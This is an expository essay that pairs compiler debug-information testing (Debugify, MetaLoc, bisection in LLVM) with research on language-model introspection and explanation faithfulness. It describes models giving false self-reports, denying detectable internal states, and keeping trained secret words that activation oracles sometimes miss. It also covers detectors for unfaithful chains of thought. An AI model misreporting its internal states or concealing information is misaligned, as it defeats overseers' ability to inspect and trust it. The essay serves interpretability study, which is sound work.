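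Because the tool plants the debug information itself, it has an exact record of what could be lost. With the option `-debugify-each`, LLVM can also test each pass in a sequence such as `-O2` separately. It plants fresh debug information before each pass, checks it afterwards and removes it, so any loss must come from that pass. In LLVM bug 43893, comparing the optimised and unoptimised builds showed that −8 was wrong, but a developer then had to find the pass responsible. Debugify also works without running the program, so developers can reuse the small examples they already have for testing a pass's code. A variant for the later, machine-level passes adds a variable record wherever the format allows one, and uses a constant where an instruction produces no value to describe.

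However, `check-debugify` tests only whether debug information survives, not whether it is true. If a faulty pass labelled the store as line 5 and the return as line 4, all the numbers would still be present. The check can even rate the worse of two passes higher, because LLVM's rules require a pass to drop the line of an instruction that it moves out of a loop. A pass that breaks this rule keeps a planted line that a correct pass would lose. In the forum discussion *[RFC] Debug info coverage tool*, a developer objected on similar grounds to the assumption that optimised code should keep every line that unoptimised code has.

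### Artificial numbers and artificial programs

An optimisation pass has little reason to treat Debugify's invented line numbers differently from real ones, but their pattern is less realistic. Debugify gives every instruction a different line, while in real programs several instructions often share one. LLVM lets a pass keep the location of an instruction that moves to another block if that block already contains an instruction with the same location, and Debugify will rarely exercise this rule. LLVM can run similar checks on a program's original debug information, but they take a long time on large projects and produce some known false alarms.

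A bigger problem may be that many of the tests in earlier sections used randomly generated programs. In *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries*, Assaiante, Di Biasio and colleagues (2026) found that the availability of debug information differed between the synthetic programs used in earlier evaluations and real-world programs. They also corrected inaccuracies in how researchers had measured it.

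Their replacement test suite uses programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests real software every day. Assaiante's *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation* reports later results from a development version of Clang 23. At `-O2`, a debugger could show 78% of the variables and stop on 61% of the lines that it could in an unoptimised build. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of 0.48. Heavily optimised builds of Assaiante and Di Luna's random programs had averaged 0.15 to 0.25. We can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of programs, because the compiler and the method of measurement had also changed.

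Whether random programs resemble real ones matters more for estimating how much debug information is missing than for finding bugs. A pass that mishandles a record in a random program has a fault, even if nobody would write such a program. But random programs may not trigger some faults that real ones do. Zhang, Jia and colleagues make this criticism of earlier tests of coverage tools, which show the parts of a program that a test has executed.

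Researchers continue to use artificial material because they lack real cases with known answers. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) describes this shortage in fuzz testing, which looks for bugs by running programs on many generated inputs. It is hard to collect enough real bugs with known causes and known triggering inputs, so one option is to plant artificial ones.

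Testing one pass at a time can miss harm that a pass causes indirectly, through later passes. DebugTuner, a framework by Assaiante and colleagues, keeps the full sequence of passes and switches off one at a time. In Clang, the inliner was the most harmful pass at every optimisation level, and switching it off improved the overall score by 10.6% at `-O1` and 12.8% at `-O3`. Assaiante and colleagues attribute much of this harm to the opportunities that inlining creates for other passes. `-debugify-each` would assign those losses to the later passes, because it gives each pass a fresh set of records.

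### Adding a concept to a model's activations

The closest language-model experiment to debugify is concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in several versions of Claude and asked the models whether they noticed anything.

To obtain a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average of its activations after similar requests about other words. The result is a vector v, a list of numbers that represents roughly what is particular to "dust". During the test, he added it to the activations a at one layer:

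a′ = a + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject thoughts into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The word "dust" did not appear in the prompt.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. The report had to come before the word itself, since the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but it makes lucky guessing a poor explanation for the 20%.

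In one failure, the model wrote that it detected nothing after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. The injected concept had influenced the response, but the self-report was false. With stronger injections, the model often wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced garbled text.

An injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey therefore repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses similar control questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. It also asks the model which of several sentences contained the injection, or which of two injections was stronger, and a general tendency to say yes can't help with these questions.

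Even a successful response may be only partly true. Claude sometimes described an injected concept as "overly intense" or reported an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey's experiment can confirm that a concept was injected and which one it was, but not these details, many of which he suspects are embellishments.

### Detecting a disturbance and naming it

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in models with downloadable weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The injection was active only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the model could later detect it only through what it had stored. The output probabilities also contained signs of detection that did not appear in the written answers.

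*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extends the test to 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". In Lindsey's earlier tests of a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, "apple" was one of the two most common words in false alarms. When a model answers "apple" after an injection, it may have detected the injection and named the concept by default.

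Detection also depends heavily on which concepts are planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests of 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The model detected 242 of them at an average rate of 66%, and the other 258 at an average of 9%. A test using only a few concepts could therefore give a high or very low detection rate for the same model, depending on which concepts were chosen.

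As in hint tests, a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives both for three versions of Gemma 3 27B:

| Version | Claims detection after an injection | Claims detection without one |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | About 40% | 42% |
| Finished model | 11% | 0% |
| Finished model with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% |

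The pretrained model says yes far more often than the finished one, but it says so just as often when nothing is there. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The pretrained model has a d′ of about 0, so its answers don't distinguish the two kinds of trial. In the last row, d′ is about 1.8. The rise from 11% to 64% suggests that the finished model often denies having an unusual internal state even though it has the information to detect one.

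Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. If a test has only normal and injected trials, a model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered its activations, so a correct report doesn't show which of the two it detected. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported injections in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general.

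This is a strong objection to describing the result as self-monitoring. It matters less for judging explanations, because even a general warning that something unusual has affected an answer could be useful. But a warning doesn't identify the cause, and the models' wrong guesses show that they often can't identify it either.

Singh and colleagues also show that a fact that seems hidden inside a model can sometimes be inferred from the input. In an earlier experiment, researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and asked the model to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.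 The model therefore didn't need access to its activations to succeed in the original experiment.

### Teaching a model a preference

An injected concept lasts for one conversation. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted a set of preferences more permanently, in the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. If ω_i is the weight of attribute i and o_i is the option's scaled value for it, the decision-maker picks the option with the higher total:

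score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and natural light a weight of −40, and the options are equal in everything else. Condo A has values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for natural light, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.1. A scores 72 − 32 = 40 and B scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses A. The training examples contained 50 such choices for each decision-maker but not the weights.

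Fine-tuning can't plant a fact as exactly as debugify does. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had the models make 5,000 new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. The calculated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 is no linear relationship.) They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the replies with the weights calculated from their choices.

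They then trained the models to report the weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they trained the models on all 100 and tested them on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom they had planted no preferences.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
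| Planted preferences, after planting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the control. The original models had never seen Macbeth's choices, and their guesses were nearly useless, so the later figures can't come from common sense about what people want in a condo. The last two rows have no such control. A model's existing idea of what Jean Valjean wants in a cereal probably resembles anyone else's, so an outsider might predict it fairly well. Training clearly improved the reports, but it may have partly taught the models to turn common sense into numbers.

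Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. The same training might have separately taught the models to choose high ceilings and to say that they value them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The paper trained a small model to begin its answers with random labels, then asked it what its first word would be. The model learned to predict the labels without any training on that question. The paper attributes this to the model associating the label with questions about the prompt as well as with the prompt itself.

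In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that models can learn to report planted preferences accurately through prolonged training on the choices alone. They also compared the parts of each model that contributed to the decision with those that contributed to the report. The two were significantly more similar in models that reported accurately than in the others. This is evidence against the decision and the report being wholly separate effects, at least in their restricted setting.

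### Easier or stranger than natural facts

Planted facts may be easier to report than the causes of ordinary answers. Lindsey's 20% comes from the best layer and strength. Plunkett and colleagues' question names the five attributes, so the model only has to say how much each one matters. In the supplier example, the difficult part would be naming the director's remark as a factor at all. Karvonen and colleagues' results also suggest that planted facts are easier, since tools that had uncovered deliberately trained behaviour did not help to predict the effects of natural influences.

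The injections may also be too strange to show how well a model reports its ordinary states. Nothing in training or normal use adds a vector to a model's activations, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how his results apply to natural conditions. A model might fail his test and still report its ordinary states well. The test also seems to depend on explaining the injections in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested that it had recognised the concept.

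One reply is that researchers rarely know the right answer for facts that arise naturally, and that such facts make causes hard to separate. If a prompt about the sea makes a model represent the sea and then mention it, the report may come from the prompt alone. Injecting "ocean" changes the internal state while the prompt stays the same, so any change in the report must come from the injection.

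A better reply is to test whether success carries over to ordinary use, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to this. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's response, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected "bread" into its activations before that point. The injection was still artificial, but the question was not about injected thoughts, and the answer depended on the model's earlier activations.

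The improvement for Jean Valjean's cereal is more direct evidence, though common sense may explain part of that improvement. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that training with planted changes improved a model's reports of naturally occurring signals, but that the benefit did not extend to neurons or layers absent from the training. So success with planted facts can carry over to natural ones, but it may not extend to a different part of the model or a different kind of cause.

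Like random programs, planted facts are probably better for finding faults than for measuring how common those faults are. Researchers can use them to show that a model's reports omit a known influence, but not yet to estimate how often its everyday explanations are faithful.

### A debugify for language models

Most of the parts for a similar test suite for language models already exist, though the design below is an inference from the two fields. The suite would plant hundreds of small facts of several kinds, because a model that can report a decision weight may be unable to name an injected concept. It would run the same tests before and after each stage of training, as `-debugify-each` does for each compiler pass.

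*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes an experiment of this kind with OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage of training. After pretraining, the model gave many false alarms. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, did not help it tell injections from control trials. It first could after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses and favours the better one. False alarms then fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections. The improvement did not appear when the researchers repeated this stage with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Testing only the finished model would not have shown at which stage the ability appeared.

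Injected concepts have to be planted afresh at each stage, and the vectors may need recalculating because training changes how a model represents a word. Planted preferences can stay in the weights while the next stage of training runs. The stage may then change the preference, the report or both, so the suite has to measure each:

| Preference after the stage | Report after the stage | Nearest compiler equivalent |
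|---|---|---|
| Still affects choices | Still accurate | The record survives and is correct |
| Still affects choices | "I do not know" | A value is available but the record is missing |
| No longer affects choices | Unchanged | A stale value, like the −8 in `l` |
| No longer affects choices | Says that it has no effect | The record changes along with the program |

The suite would measure the choices as well as the reports, so it would avoid debugify's main weakness, which is counting a report as a success merely because it survives.

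Controls would need as much attention as the planted facts. Some trials should contain no injection, and some copies of the model should receive the same amount of fine-tuning on choices that follow no consistent preference. Suppose that before a stage of training, a model reports 60 of 200 planted facts and makes 10 false claims in 200 control trials. Afterwards it reports 90 planted facts but makes 60 false claims. Although it reports more of the planted facts, d′ has fallen from about 1.1 to 0.4, so its reports have become less informative.

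Trials like Singh and colleagues' gaslight condition would show whether the model can tell a planted state from an unusual prompt. The suite also needs a case that it should certainly detect, because a broken test could also produce a score of zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which already combines several of these controls for injected concepts, uses a model trained to notice injections. On kinds of injection absent from its training, that model reached a d′ of 5.15, equivalent to detecting 99.5% of injections with false alarms in 0.5% of control trials. If an ordinary model then scores close to zero on the same test, the test is probably not at fault.

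## Checking an explanation against the internal steps

A developer who knows that a debug record is wrong still has to find the code that made it wrong. LLVM runs a program through a long sequence of passes, and comparing the optimised build with the unoptimised one shows only that the fault lies in one of those passes or in the debugger. To find the cause, the developer has to examine what the compiler does between its input and its output. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustifying Debug Information Updates in LLVM via Control-Flow Conformance Analysis* that many reported faults in LLVM's debug information remain open.

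### Bisection

Developers usually narrow the search by bisection. LLVM's `opt-bisect` tool stops the sequence of passes at a chosen point. If the fault is absent after pass 50 and present after pass 100, the developer tries pass 75 and keeps halving the range, so searching a hundred passes takes at most seven tests.

Di Luna and colleagues sorted their thousands of violations by applying passes one after another until each violation appeared. They repeated the search on six versions of Clang and recorded the pass at which the violation appeared in each, which gave every faulty program a "fingerprint". Programs with the same fingerprint are probably affected by the same bug, so someone has to examine only one of them. The sorting was imperfect, since a single bug produced 756 violations with 120 different fingerprints. GCC and the Rust compiler had no equivalent of `opt-bisect`, so the researchers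 sorted those compilers' violations by hand.

Bisection finds a pass but not the mistake inside it. It may find the wrong pass if an early pass leaves a bad record that the debugger shows only after a later pass has changed the surrounding code. Bisection also needs a visible fault to start from, and Di Luna and colleagues' rules don't detect a line number that disappears.

### Working out what the record should be

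Huang and colleagues built MetaLoc, a tool that monitors a pass while it runs. MetaLoc works out which source line each changed instruction should have, then compares this with the line the pass gave it.

This is possible because LLVM's passes mostly change a program by calling a small set of standard functions. Four kinds of call show where an instruction in the new program came from:

| Operation | What the pass does | What MetaLoc records |
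|---|---|---|
| Create | Makes a new instruction | The instruction needs a line |
| Clone | Copies an existing instruction | The copy comes from the original |
| Move | Puts an instruction somewhere else | The instruction comes from its old position |
| Replace | Makes the program use one instruction's result in place of another's | The new instruction stands in for the old one |

For each changed instruction, MetaLoc collects two sets of source lines. L(new) contains every line on any path through the optimised program that includes the changed instruction. L(old) contains every line on any path through the original program that includes the instruction or instructions it came from. The sets determine what the pass should do:

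- If L(new) ⊈ L(old), drop the line.
- If L(new) ⊆ L(old) and there is one original instruction, keep its line.
- If L(new) ⊆ L(old) and there are several originals, merge their lines.

An extra line in L(new) suggests that the instruction now runs in situations where the original did not. If the instruction kept its old line number, the debugger could show a line that the source program never reached.

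MetaLoc's rule follows the principle that optimisation may remove lines from a path through the program but must not add any. This resembles Di Luna and colleagues' line invariant, but it covers every path through the code, including those a test run never takes. A compiler could satisfy the principle by dropping every line, so the rule keeps or merges lines wherever that adds nothing false.

### The branch that never ran

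One of the bugs MetaLoc found involves `recursion`, a short C function that takes a whole number `a` and can call itself:

| Line | What the source program does there |
|---|---|
| 2 | Checks whether `a` is 2, and skips to line 10 if not |
| 3 | Stores `a` − 1 in `sub` |
| 4 | Goes to line 5 if `a` is odd, and to line 7 if it is even |
| 5 | Calls `recursion` with `sub`, adds 1 to the result and returns it |
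| 7 | Calls `recursion` with `sub`, multiplies the result by 2 and returns it |
| 10 | Returns 0 |
| 11 | Ends the function |

A call to `recursion(2)` goes from line 4 to line 7, so line 5 never runs. In the optimised build, LLDB stopped at line 5 anyway and showed `a` as 2. A developer would have to conclude that the program had treated 2 as an odd number.

The pass at fault turns a function's calls to itself into a loop, which saves memory. Line 5 is awkward to convert because the program still has to add 1 after the inner call returns. The pass therefore makes the program keep a running total. The program adds 1 to the total and jumps back to the start of the function. Any `return` that ends the loop then has to add the total to its own result.

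Line 7 therefore needs an addition after its multiplication. The pass makes one by cloning the addition from line 5. The clone computes the right number but keeps the label "line 5" in a branch where line 5 does not belong.

MetaLoc records the clone operation and compares the paths:

| Instruction | Source lines on its path |
|---|---|
| Original addition | 2, 3, 4, 5, 11 |
| Cloned addition | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 |

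Line 7 appears only in the second set, so the pass should have dropped the clone's line, but it kept it. MetaLoc reported the disagreement and where to correct it in LLVM's code. The fix added one line of code, which drops the location.

### Forty-six errors

Huang and colleagues first tested MetaLoc on 31 corrections that LLVM's developers had already made. It produced the same correction in 30 of them. In the other case, it dropped a line instead of merging several, because MetaLoc could not identify all the original instructions from the four operations.

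The researchers then ran LLVM's passes on the project's own regression tests, using `debugify` to give every instruction a line number. MetaLoc found 46 previously unknown errors in 18 passes, with no false positives. They wrote patches for all 46, and LLVM's developers accepted them. Eight of the errors were older than LLVM 3.0, released in December 2011.

In 37 of the 46 cases, the pass lost a line it should have kept, and in the other nine it left a misleading one. Assaiante and Di Luna had found a similar pattern for variables.

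The analysis also found two mistakes in LLVM's official guide for pass authors, both of which could lead them to lose information. In one example, the guide recommended dropping the location when a pass combines identical instructions from different branches, although merging their locations would add nothing false. In another, it recommended merging locations only when the instructions came from the two sides of a simple fork, which left out forks with more branches.

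MetaLoc misses some changes because some passes rebuild code through functions it does not monitor. It could apply its checks in only 54 of the 80 passes the researchers considered. It also checks only source lines, so it would not have caught the false variable value of −8 in LLVM bug 43893.

### Turning a model's activations into words

A language-model equivalent of MetaLoc would have to observe how a model reaches an answer and work out from that what the explanation should contain. Most training methods for faithfulness do not attempt this. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, for example, scores a chain of thought with a prediction test and never examines the model's internals.

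*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* comes closer. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activations at any layer into words. For each layer, researchers measure how small changes in its activations affect the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over ordinary text gives a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens then computes

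word scores = W · norm(J h)

where "norm" rescales the numbers and W is the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word. High scores mark words that the activation inclines the model to write, now or later.

The paper's detector, VERITAS, learns from chains of thought that carry a label, faithful or unfaithful. It works in four steps:

1. Pair a faithful chain with an unfaithful one for the same question, divide each into five phases, and average the difference in activations at every layer and phase.
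2. Use the lens to find the words that best match this difference.
3. For a new chain, measure how strongly the activations match these words, where they do so, and how the match changes from one layer or phase to the next.
4. Give these measurements to a simple classifier, which decides whether the chain is faithful.

The paper tests the method on five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for faithful chains and one for unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. These are averages over the five datasets:

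| Method | Activations from Qwen3 4B | Activations from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 75% | 74% |
| Following the probability of the answer as the text grows | 66% | 61% |
| Classifier using activations at the last token of the chain | 64% | 64% |
| Cutting the text short, as Lanham and colleagues did | 61% | 56% |
| Another model reading the text as a judge | 58% | 50% |

The judges that read the text scored very poorly (last row), but they were small models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a stronger judge might do much better. The comparison also favours VERITAS because the table reports its best-scoring set of features, while the classifiers on raw activations used one fixed layer.

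A more serious problem is that most of the activations came from a model that hadn't written the text. Ten other models had written the chains in one dataset, and a group of four had written those in the rest. The researchers fed these chains to Qwen or Llama and recorded its activations as it processed them. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the four, but otherwise the measurements describe how one model processes another's explanation, so they can't show whether the explanation matched the computation of the model that wrote it.

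The detector may instead be responding to properties of the text. In the dataset with ten writers, a chain counts as faithful if it admits relying on a misleading hint. The words that best identified faithful chains in that dataset included "text", "provided" and "statement", which a model might well represent while reading a sentence about a hint. A classifier trained on one of the other four datasets kept 88–90% of its accuracy on another, so it had not just memorised one set of questions. The natural next test is still to run the method on the model that wrote the text, as it writes.

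### Training a model to describe its own computation

Another approach is to make a model's statements about its internals accurate through training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used questions that an experiment can answer:

| Question | How the researchers found the answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | An automated method finds a description that predicts when the feature is active |
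| What happens if this activation changes? | Run the model with an activation taken from another prompt |
| What happens without this part of the prompt? | Delete the part and run the model again |

In the second kind of experiment, the prompt might be "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace one of the model's activations on this prompt with the matching activation from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy. They then train an explainer model to predict the result. In the third kind, they add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and train the explainer to predict the effect of removing it.

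To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they trained two explainers on the same facts about Qwen3 8B. One began as a copy of Qwen3 8B and the other as Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each gave the complete right answer:

| Explainer | Changed activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

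Training mattered far more than identity. The untrained model said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half. Here, the untrained model did not use whatever access it had to its own workings.

Self-explanation has a real advantage in this experiment, but that advantage need not come from introspection. To predict its answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can work out how it would answer the question. Llama has different knowledge and will often choose a different option. The results for features also suggest that the advantage comes from similarity between the explainer and the target. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, its own copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing features, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions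 scored 77.1. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. Li, Guo and colleagues also find that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's.

This may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate explanation. A user could learn from a trained explainer that the director's remark probably changed the recommendation of supplier A, without running the model again. But the explainer is trained on the experiments' results and copies their errors. On one measure, its feature descriptions fitted the features slightly better than the official descriptions did, which shows that the official ones were noisy. Li, Guo and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, such explanations must always be confirmed with more rigorous methods.

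### Asking questions about activations

Both of those methods answer a fixed set of questions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

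h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracles' training data contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions in the prompt. In others it classified a text, for example by whether a statement was true, or predicted the words before or after the activations it received.

The tests were quite different from the training. One used models that others had trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The word was absent from the prompt, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another test, the model followed a secret instruction that it had decoded from its prompt, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any type on three of the four kinds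 of test.

In principle, a researcher could use an oracle to check a chain of thought directly. The researcher would give it the activations from just before a model recommends supplier A, ask what information is influencing the choice, and compare the reply with the reasons in the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested oracles on secrets that researchers had trained into models, not on everyday reasons like these. They warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached its reply, so the researcher would be comparing one unexplained explanation with another.

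### When the activation reader is wrong

Any model that describes activations can answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated earlier tests of such models and, as a control, gave a model the original text instead of the activations. A typical question was about the currency of a country named in the text.

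| Model | Trained activation reader | Same model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 68% |

The readers' success is therefore not evidence that they found anything in the activations beyond the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same difficulty, that a reader can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text.

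The researchers then made up people with favourite foods, drinks and games. They trained the reader on these facts, but not the model under study, and gave the reader the model's activations from prompts that contained the names. Since the model had never been trained on the facts, a faithful reader should have scored zero. The trained reader gave the made-up answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact, so it was presenting facts from its own training as if they had come from the model.

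Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran the reverse test, using facts that only the model under study had learned. Their oracles for models with downloadable weights named the right fact about 14% of the time, up from about 5% before training. So activation readers can extract some knowledge they lack, but one can't tell from a single reply which model the knowledge came from.

A reader can also learn to ignore something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3 8B to play the guessing game with five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon". They expected that an oracle trained on the activations of the "leaf" model would become especially good at finding "leaf". For models trained only on the game and willing to give clues, the opposite happened:

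| Oracle's training activations | Names the secret word |
|---|---|
| Original model with no secret | 94% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% |

When one model had both secrets, the "leaf" oracle could still find "moon" but tended to miss "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. One plausible reason is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout the "leaf" oracle's training but didn't help it answer the training questions, so it learned to ignore them.

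The failure would be hard to notice from the replies alone, because the oracle often named a wrong word with confidence. Bersia and Gaintseva found it by using other tools on the oracle. A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations well above chance, although the oracle didn't say it. They then did something close to bisection, removing the oracle's extra training from one block of layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the secret word.

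### Reading the same data with two tools

Compiler developers have the same problem, because they usually see debug information through a debugger that may itself have bugs. Di Luna and colleagues found one such bug by compiling a program with GCC and reading the result with LLDB, which normally reads Clang's output. The program called a function `b` once, but LLDB made it look like two calls. GCC's record was correct, but LLDB had misread a line-table command that toggles the marker for instructions where a statement begins.

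Testing Clang only with LLDB could have missed this. Some of the same people work on both, so the compiler and the debugger can share a misunderstanding of DWARF that hides the error. The same is true of GCC and its usual debugger, GDB. Di Luna and colleagues therefore recommend testing compilers with debuggers from other projects.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to read the same activations with tools that different people built using different methods. A researcher might ask an oracle whether the director's remark affected a recommendation, look for a matching feature in a graph like those of Lindsey and colleagues, and train a simple classifier to detect the remark's influence. This procedure is an inference from the compiler case, though Bersia and Gaintseva's checks are a small example of it.

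The benefit depends on whether the tools make different mistakes. Suppose two tools answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and are both wrong on 4%, so about 6% of their shared answers are false. If they are always wrong on the same questions, they agree every time and 20% of their shared answers are false. Two oracles that began as copies of the same model and learned from the same examples are probably closer to the second case.

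Disagreements between interpretability tools are also harder to settle than disagreements between debuggers. When LLDB and GDB interpret a record differently, developers can look up the correct meaning in the DWARF standard. No standard defines what an activation means, so the best available way to settle a disagreement is to intervene on the model. If one tool shows that the remark mattered and another does not, the researcher can remove the feature in question and see whether the model still recommends supplier A.

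### The missing list of operations

MetaLoc can determine what a record should contain because it has a list of the operations that connect the old program to the new one. If a pass clones an addition, MetaLoc can identify the original instruction and the line it had.

A language model's computation is, in a sense, even better documented. Every activation follows from earlier ones by a known formula, and a researcher with the weights can recompute all of them. But the formula only relates numbers to other numbers. The activations don't come with labels such as "Dallas" or "the director's preference", whereas the addition in `recursion` already has the label "line 5" before the pass begins. Researchers have to infer the activations' labels with the same kinds of tool that produce the errors described above, and then infer how the labelled parts affect each other.

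Training offers no better starting point. It would help to know that a certain update copied a method of addition from one part of the model to another without copying the model's description of it. But an update adjusts a vast number of weights by small amounts, and nobody has a list of meaningful operations to divide it into. Researchers can test a model after each stage of training, as they did for OLMo's ability to detect injected concepts. This is the equivalent of bisection, but it only narrows a change down to a stage.

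A mismatch is weaker evidence of an error in a language model's explanation than in a compiler's debug information. In all 46 mismatches that the researchers reported between MetaLoc and a compiler pass, the pass was wrong. When an activation reader's output conflicts with a chain of thought, the chain of thought may be false, the output may come from the reader's own training rather than the activations, or the two may correctly describe different parts of the computation.

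Researchers can still establish individual links by experiment. If they replace one activation from the Paris prompt with its counterpart from the Rome prompt and the answer changes to Italy, this shows that the answer depended on something the activation carried. This is good evidence, but only about one step in one prompt. MetaLoc gets the links for every monitored operation from one run of the pass, which took about 15 milliseconds per test.

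## What it costs to keep explanations accurate

MetaLoc's 46 corrections improved LLVM's debug information without slowing down any compiled program. But when the optimised program has discarded a value, accuracy requires developers to accept a slower or larger program, or to do extra work once someone starts debugging.

### Repairing the records

Assaiante and Di Luna measured what one repair achieved in GCC. The fault was in `cleanup_tree_cfg`, a routine that many optimisation passes share. Repairing it removed violations that came from 68 different passes or combinations of passes. At `-O1`, the share of variables that a debugger could show rose from 85.6% to 86.3%. The share at `-Og`, the level GCC recommends for debugging, was 87.6%. Assaiante and Di Luna say that the repair closed almost half the gap between the two levels, but their figures give a smaller fraction:

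(0.8633 − 0.8562) / (0.8758 − 0.8562) = 0.36

The compiled programs were not timed, but the repair should add no run-time overhead because GCC's developers don't allow debug information to change the machine code.

A partial repair to LLVM's strength-reduction pass, which replaces loop counters with pointers, had a larger effect, cutting the violations that Assaiante and Di Luna had traced to the pass from 454 to 89. Stinnett and Kell describe one repair to the pass that now lets LLVM, in some cases, keep a formula for the counter instead of dropping its record.

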